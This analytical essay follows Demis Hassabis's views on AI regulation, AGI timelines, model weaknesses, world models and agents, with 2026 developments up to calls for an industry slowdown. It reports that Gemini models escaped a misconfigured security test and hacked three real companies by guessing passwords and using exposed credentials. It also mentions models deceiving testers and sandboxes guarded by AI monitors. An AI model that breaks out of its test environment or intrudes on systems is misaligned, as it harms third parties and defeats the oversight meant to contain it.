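Hassabis was glad that governments were setting up AI safety institutes before the stakes became very high, but he was less eager for new laws. He said a law written five years earlier would have regulated something completely different from generative AI, and that in another five years agents might carry the highest risks. He would first "beef up existing regulations" in fields such as health and transport, as governments had done for mobile phones and the internet. He also thought governments should learn to test the most advanced systems, for which good tests of dangerous abilities were still missing. Rules based on what they learned might make sense "maybe in a couple years time".

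Sector rules are a reasonable start for an AI that reads medical scans, because health regulators already know the harm a wrong diagnosis can do. They are much less useful for a general model that deceives its testers, because no sector's regulator is responsible for it.

Stein-Perlman found Hassabis reasonable but was "somewhat disappointed" by how little he said about risks and safety plans and by his "sit tight and assess" attitude to regulation. Stein-Perlman thought governments could already design a lasting licensing system for large training runs, require more transparency from laboratories and prepare the means to order a pause. He added that Hassabis was no worse than anyone else in the industry. One reader of the notes found it refreshing to hear from a leader who didn't call his own systems AGI.

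The complaint about safety plans is fair to Hassabis, who told Fry that misuse by people and an AI "going off the rails" need different solutions but did not describe them. It is slightly unfair to the series, because two weeks later Fry interviewed Anca Dragan, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AI safety and alignment.

Stein-Perlman has the better argument on regulation. Hassabis wanted to wait mainly because nobody knew what kind of AI would come next, but a licence based on the amount of computation applies to chatbots and agents alike. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force two weeks before the episode, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold will become outdated as better methods achieve the same ability with less computation, but a regulator can revise it fairly easily, and a duty to report what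 a laboratory has built would need hardly any revision.

The couple of years Hassabis had in mind ended in August 2026. In June 2026 he was still asking for "smart regulation" that would be "fleet-footed", and worrying about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

He also wanted international cooperation, because an AI released in China would not stay there. He still thought the best path for the last few years before AGI was a "CERN for AI", modeled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. The idea grew out of the "Avengers" plan he had described in 2022, in which scientists would gather during a pause to study existing systems. In the CERN version they would build AGI together, and the notes contain no mention of a pause. The comparison is somewhat flattering, because CERN's members share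 their results easily only since discoveries like the Higgs boson have no commercial or military use.

Hassabis wanted people and countries to have their own systems once AGI existed, rather than all sharing one. These systems would be built on architectures that the international project had proved safe. The plan depends heavily on those proofs, because if they left any room for misuse, wide distribution would bring back the problem he saw in open models.

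### The forecast and the invention test

Hassabis said of AGI, "I wouldn't be surprised if it comes in the next decade." In 2022 he had said "the next decade or two", so the far end of his range had moved from 2042 to 2034. He also recalled that he and his co-founders had planned DeepMind in 2010 as a 20-year project. Such projects usually stay 20 years away, but he thought this one was on track, which points to about 2030 and is a bolder claim than saying he wouldn't be surprised.

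Hassabis also told Fry that AI could beat anyone at Go and was close to being a real help in proving theorems, but that nobody knew how to design a system that could invent Go or come up with the Riemann hypothesis.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, while studying how many prime numbers are below a given number. The answer depends on the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Riemann thought it very likely that all the points where the function is zero, apart from an easily described set, have real part 1/2. He briefly tried to prove this, then moved on because he did not need a proof for his immediate purpose.

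On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits Claude with the solution. According to press reports collected in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), the work took months and an expert guided it.

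The proof went well beyond the help with theorems that Hassabis had expected soon. It does not pass his test, because he asked for a system that could pose the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude knew which statement they wanted to prove and could use Lean to check their proof. No similar check can show whether a conjecture is good. Most true statements are dull, and mathematicians needed decades to find out how much follows from Riemann's hypothesis.

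Posing and proving overlap somewhat, though, because someone has to think of the many intermediate statements that a long proof needs. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof", and outsiders can't easily tell how many of those ideas were Claude's.

Computers had also passed easier versions of the test before Hassabis described it. In 2007 a program by the researcher Cameron Browne invented Yavalath, a board game that people buy and play. In 2021 DeepMind's machine learning led mathematicians to a new conjecture about knots, which they then proved. Neither is comparable with Go or the Riemann hypothesis, so the test is about depth. One could roughly measure a game's depth by letting programs play it and counting the distinct levels of skill that emerge. It is much less clear how to measure a conjecture's depth.

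### After the Nobel Prize

On 9 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to David Baker for designing proteins by computer. Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for predicting protein structures (Royal Society, *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024*, 2024). Six weeks later, Hassabis spoke to Fry at the AI for Science Forum, which Google DeepMind and the Royal Society co-hosted. According to Google DeepMind, they discussed quantum computers, the "surprising power of Turing machines" and the use of AI in work on plastic-eating enzymes and the nuclear pore complex.

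The nuclear pore complex is a ring of about a thousand protein molecules that controls what enters and leaves the nucleus of a cell. It is too big and flexible for biologists to work out its whole structure at once. In 2022 researchers fitted AlphaFold's predictions for the separate parts into microscope images of the whole, which were too blurred to show the detail. In the enzyme work, researchers at the University of Portsmouth aim to design proteins that digest plastic. In his lecture slides the next month, Hassabis put AlphaFold's users at more than two million researchers in 190 countries.

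In 1936 Alan Turing described the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of an ordinary computer. Many physicists expect that some problems in chemistry will need quantum computers, because a full description of n interacting particles with two states each can take 2ⁿ numbers. Hassabis believes ordinary computers can do far more than this suggests. A protein could fold in perhaps 10³⁰⁰ ways, yet AlphaFold usually predicts the right one within minutes on conventional chips. In his Nobel lecture he conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently model any pattern found in nature, and he defended the idea on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2025 (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*).

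AlphaFold only partly supports the conjecture. It predicts a protein's final shape without calculating how electrons behave during folding, and it could learn to do this from the many structures that experimenters had already solved. A room-temperature superconductor, one of Hassabis's hopes in 2019, depends on how electrons behave, and there are no known examples at normal pressure to learn from.

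## The December 2025 interview: missing abilities, agents and weak institutions

Fry and Hassabis recorded their fourth long interview in late November 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3, and the episode came out on 16 December. Two machine-made transcripts circulate. *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025) is the fuller one. The other has been tidied and differs in small ways, but the words quoted here are the same in both.

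Gemini 3 led a range of benchmarks, and Fry called it exceptional. Hassabis was pleased with it but spent much of the interview discussing what such models could not do.

He had less to report on his root node problems, and AlphaFold was still his main proof that the idea works. Google DeepMind had just deepened its partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a start-up building reactors that hold hot plasma in place with magnets. He also thought better batteries and a room-temperature superconductor were "on the cards", but gave no date for either.

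### What the models lacked

Fry asked why models that win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still make basic mistakes in school mathematics. Hassabis thought this inconsistency was one of the main reasons they were not yet AGI. He would expect an AGI to be consistent, but current systems were "jagged", performing at PhD level in some things and below high school level in others. He was surprised that they could not even play a decent game of chess.

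Some of these mistakes have mundane causes. Software splits text into pieces and converts each piece to a number before a language model receives it, so a long word may arrive as two or three numbers. To count the letters, the model must have learned how each piece is spelled. Hassabis thought engineers could fix each of these faults, "and then you can see what's left".

Reasoning was a bigger problem. "Maybe we're only 50% of the way there," Hassabis said. Models such as Gemini 3 could work through intermediate steps before answering, but did not reliably use that time to check their work or look things up with other software.

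Fry also asked whether Gemini could report how confident it was, as AlphaFold does for each part of a predicted structure. Hassabis said it needed to, because many hallucinations (confident false statements) occur when a model answers a question it should have declined. Fry suggested that the model must already have a probability for each next word. It does, but those probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so 20 words at 0.9 each give about 0.12. The sentence may still be certainly true, since most of the other 0.88 could belong to different wordings of the same fact. A popular myth can have a high probability because it is usually repeated in the same words. Hassabis wanted models to review a whole statement before giving it to the user. This is harder than AlphaFold's task, because AlphaFold's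 developers could compare its predictions with measured structures, and nobody has a set of correct answers to everything people ask a chatbot.

The last gap he named was continual learning. He said that once developers have trained and released models, they "don't continue to learn out in the world like we would". Legg had outlined a remedy in the episode that Google DeepMind released five days earlier. A system could store new information in a separate memory for events, and its developers could gradually train that information back into the model. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026) that continual learning "has not been cracked yet".

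Hassabis compared current models with AlphaGo, which started with human games and added search on top. Gemini likewise starts with human knowledge, from most of the internet, but the search on top is still crude. A system like AlphaZero, which discovers knowledge for itself, would come later and be harder to build. So he didn't think the limits of human knowledge were holding models back yet. The problem was that nobody could use the knowledge already in the models as reliably as AlphaGo used its training.

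### No wall, but smaller steps

A year earlier, many people had expected progress to stall as developers ran out of text to train on. Hassabis said Google DeepMind had never seen progress stall, though returns were perhaps diminishing. He complained that people treat growth as either exponential or finished, when "there's a lot of room between those two regimes".

A well-known 2020 study by researchers at OpenAI supports him. It found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. The returns diminish quickly as computation grows, but they do not stop, and a small fall in prediction error can make a large difference to what a model can do.

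Hassabis also said that models can address the shortage of text by generating their own training data in coding and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answers. This helps much less in history or medicine, so such training could make performance more uneven across subjects for a while.

Hassabis said that about half of Google DeepMind's effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and he bet that "you're going to need both to get to AGI". He liked it when progress became harder, because he thought Google had the deepest group of researchers. That claim also promoted the company, but the transformer, AlphaGo and AlphaZero give it some support.

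### Genie, SIMA and the limits of simulation

Hassabis called world models and simulations probably his longest-standing passion. A world model has learned how an environment behaves and can predict or generate what happens next. He thought language, though richer than he had expected, leaves out a lot about space, movement, touch and smell. A robot or an assistant in a pair of glasses would need that knowledge.

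His example combined two of the company's systems. Genie generates an interactive world as somebody moves through it. SIMA is an agent that acts in virtual worlds, including commercial games such as *No Man's Sky*, and uses Gemini to follow instructions in ordinary language. The researchers put a SIMA agent into a world that Genie was generating. As the agent tries to carry out its task, Genie generates the world in response to its actions, as it would for any other player. If another program sets the tasks and makes them steadily harder, Hassabis said, "you almost have infinite training examples".

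The examples are only as good as Genie's physics. If Genie sometimes lets an object slide through a wall, an agent rewarded for reaching the other side may learn to push things through walls, which is useless to a robot. Hassabis acknowledged that the worlds looked right to a casual viewer but were "not accurate enough yet to rely on for, say, robotics". His researchers were using game engines, whose physics is accurate, to build a set of tests like school laboratory exercises. For example, a ball that rolls from rest down a straight slope should go four times as far in two seconds as in one, which a tester can measure in a generated video.

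This weakens his claim a few minutes earlier that a system able to generate a realistic world must in a sense have understood it. A video can look realistic and still violate Newton's laws, so generation is good evidence of understanding only if somebody measures the result.

Fry then told Hassabis that in their first interview he had liked the theory that consciousness is a consequence of evolution. The published 2019 transcript has no such remark. Hassabis accepted the premise and said he would love to rerun evolution in a simulation millions of times, with slightly different starting conditions, to study the origins of life and consciousness. When Fry asked whether this might be dangerous, he replied that researchers could run it in "pretty safe sandboxes", perhaps cut off from any network, with other AI systems watching for anything worrying.

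Hassabis said the central question of his life is how much a computer can simulate. In line with his Nobel lecture, he guessed that a Turing machine might be able to model everything in the universe. "Nobody's found anything in the universe that's non-computable," he said, and Fry added, "So far."

The guess is less bold than it sounds because it mixes the question of whether an ordinary computer can simulate nature at all with the question of whether it can do so fast enough. An ordinary computer can already simulate any quantum system in principle, but it may need an impossibly long time, and his friends in quantum computing disagree with him about speed. Protein folding and Go, which he cited in support, are also evidence about speed. Hassabis also said that if consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes, ordinary computers will never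 have it. But ordinary quantum effects would not put the brain beyond computation, and Penrose's argument requires new physics that no computer could simulate.

### Five to ten years

While complaining that governments were slow, Hassabis mentioned that "even our timelines" for AGI were five to ten years, or roughly the end of 2030 to the end of 2035. In January 2025 he had told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was "probably three to five years away", or 2028 to 2030. His range had moved later by several years in eleven months, although "our" may mean that the December estimate was the company's view.

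Legg sounded more impatient. He guessed that minimal AGI was "probably about two or so" years away, and allowed for anything from one to five, but he was forecasting something easier than Hassabis was. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive things that people typically can. Legg's proposed test is strict. A system would first have to match typical human performance on every one of perhaps thousands of tasks. Then a team with permission to look inside the system would spend a month or two searching for any ordinary cognitive task it fails. Legg's full AGI can also do what exceptional people can, such as inventing new theories in physics. Hassabis's standard is closer to that. He had told Kantrowitz that an AGI should be able to come up with relativity from what Einstein knew, so he and Legg probably disagree less than their dates suggest.

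A more serious objection to Hassabis's dates is that they fit badly with his list of missing abilities. In January 2025 the list contained reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent hypotheses. By December he was also stressing continual learning and confidence. Researchers have worked on most of these for decades. Hassabis did not seem sure that the list was complete, since he expected to fix the known faults and then see what was left. If four abilities each have an 80% chance of arriving within some period, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting all four is 41%.

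His own account contains a partial answer. The chances are not independent, because several of the gaps may have the same cause. He expected models to judge their confidence by going back over what they had written, and doing this well would also reduce careless mistakes in logic. Better checking could therefore close three of the gaps in the December list, and he thought researchers were already halfway there. Legg, too, saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing the weaknesses he listed. Continual learning is harder to fix, because checking its work does not help a model remember what it did last week. The objection seems to justify a wider range than Hassabis gives, with a long tail after 2035, but it does not show that 2030 is unrealistic.

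In 2026 Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI moved closer again. In a conversation at Stanford, published in June (McDowell, 2026), he said AGI was only a few years away, "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year" ("20, 30" is evidently a mistranscription of 2030). He said agents had started to become really useful that year and that several things had arrived sooner than he expected. In July he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". The year 2030 falls just about within all three ranges he has given since January 2025.

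### Ten times bigger and ten times faster

Hassabis had been reading about the Industrial Revolution. He credited it with modern medicine and lower child mortality, and said nobody would want to go back. But it took about a century, put different groups out of work at different times, and forced people to invent institutions such as trade unions. He expected the change from AI to be ten times bigger and ten times faster, taking a decade instead of a century.

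At Stanford he multiplied the two figures, got a hundred, and called even that "probably an underestimate". The hundred measures pace, because ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year. He has not said what kind of change he is measuring. It almost certainly isn't income, since output per person in Britain grew by very roughly half a percent a year in the century after 1760, and a hundred times that would be 50% a year. The comparison makes more sense as a warning that people will have only years to adapt, while their ancestors had generations.

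Legg had told Fry that the exchange of labour for resources may stop working after AGI. In the nearer term, he said, a company that once needed 100 software engineers might need 20. Hassabis thought a universal basic income might be part of the solution but called it an add-on to the present system. He was more interested in letting people vote with credits on how to spend public money, for example on a playground or an extra classroom. People who consistently chose projects that proved popular would get more influence next time. He offered this idea as brainstorming. It would reward people for predicting majority taste, so a minority with different needs could be outvoted and then lose influence. He was also unsure what would give people purpose if they no longer had to provide for their families.

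### The race and the warning shot

Fry reminded Hassabis that he had recently said he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and perhaps cured cancer first. He replied that chatbots had brought in a lot of money, which sped up research, and that the public could use models only a few months behind the best. (He thought some of the money was foolish, such as that going to brand-new start-ups valued at tens of billions of dollars.) But chatbots had also created a "pretty crazy race condition" among companies and countries, which made rigorous science harder. He believed Google DeepMind was getting the balance right. At Stanford he guessed that his preferred route, a shared research facility like CERN, might have delayed AGI by ten years.

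Hassabis was worried that so few people were preparing. Existing international institutions were "very fragmented and not very influential", and five to ten years is a short time to build new ones. Geopolitical tension made cooperation harder, and he pointed to the difficulty of agreeing on climate change. He hoped people would notice AI products becoming more powerful, and that their concern would eventually reach governments.

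In the meantime, Hassabis put some trust in customers. He expected "cowboy operations" to lose business because companies that rent agents will ask what the agents might do to their data. Customers will probably avoid agents that could harm them, but the argument is much less convincing about harm to anyone else, because a buyer has little reason to pay extra for a stranger's safety. Customers may also want things that are bad for them. Hassabis said Google had given Gemini 3 almost a "scientific personality" that would push back if a user claimed the earth was flat, but that the company had to balance this against people's wish for support.

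Hassabis later described the market differently at Stanford, as a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two laboratories can each test a model for longer or release it at once. If both test, each gets 3 points; if both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get 1 point each instead of 3. Hassabis said that a laboratory that defects has some advantage, and that changing this would take some form of government involvement. This account is better than his earlier one, and in it customers have a fairly small role in keeping laboratories careful.

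Fry asked whether it would take an incident to make everyone pay attention. Hassabis hoped not. He thought that most of the main laboratories were fairly responsible but that rogue states, rogue organisations or people building on open models might cause an accident. With luck, it would be "medium-sized" and serve as a "warning shot", after which countries might agree on basic standards. Relying on this is uncomfortable because nobody can control how severe an accident will be, and it would have to be bad enough to make governments act but mild enough to recover from.

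### Agents in 2026

Asked what made him most apprehensive about the next decade, Hassabis named agents. He said current systems were passive because a person supplied the question and the energy. Agents would be more autonomous, and he was "quite worried about what those sorts of systems will be able to do" in two or three years. Google DeepMind was working on cyber defence for a world with "millions of agents roaming around on the internet".

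In May 2026, five months after the interview, Gemini models broke into the servers of three real companies, as Google later confirmed to reporters. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, the outside security firm Irregular was testing the models and had apparently configured the test wrongly, which let them onto the open web. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Gemini searched the internet, guessed passwords in one case and found publicly exposed login details in the others. It reportedly took no information. Google said the companies had been told and testing procedures had changed. The incident became public only in September, and TechSpot, in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), accused Google of keeping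 it quiet for months. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents that summer.

Hassabis was right about the kind of danger but too relaxed about when it would start. This incident was a test of hacking ability that involved a human mistake, whereas he had been talking about agents at large on the internet. It still counts against two of his reassurances. The sandbox leaked because somebody set it up badly, and the same can happen to a simulation of evolution. The accident also came from one of the responsible laboratories, his own, while it was doing safety work. Customer pressure could not have protected the three companies, because they were not choosing between suppliers of agents.

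### Backing a slowdown

By July 2026, Hassabis was treating AI's existing cybersecurity risks as an early warning of worse ones, including biological and nuclear dangers, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). In an essay that month, he proposed a new standards body. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is funded by American stockbroking firms and regulates them under government supervision. The new body would be funded by industry, staffed by technical experts and overseen by the US government. It would examine the most advanced models before release and, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports, could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

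The design addresses the prisoners' dilemma fairly well within the United States, because a laboratory can wait without falling behind if its rivals have to wait too. Its weak point is China, whose laboratories have no obvious reason to obey an American oversight body.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies need to pace the development of their most advanced models. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes the post Hassabis wrote that evening: "The details need working through, but the direction is correct". Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind by then, and the post did not commit Google to anything. His support is still notable because he had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter on the grounds that it could not bind China. Amodei's plan partly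 addresses that problem, since he would slow down only as much as the American lead over China allows.

The warning shot may not have worked quite as Hassabis had hoped. Google's incident was not yet public, and Berkowitz puts more weight on frightened voters, unpopular data centres and the coming midterm elections. The cooperation that followed was also limited. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement by the start of December. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's latest proposals "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups cannot. Hassabis's standards body could face the same objection, although a rule that covers only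 the most advanced models would spare most small companies.

On 30 November Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Governments could sign such a pact without agreeing on who inspects a laboratory or what happens if it refuses. Hassabis's July proposal had tried to answer those questions, though only for one country.
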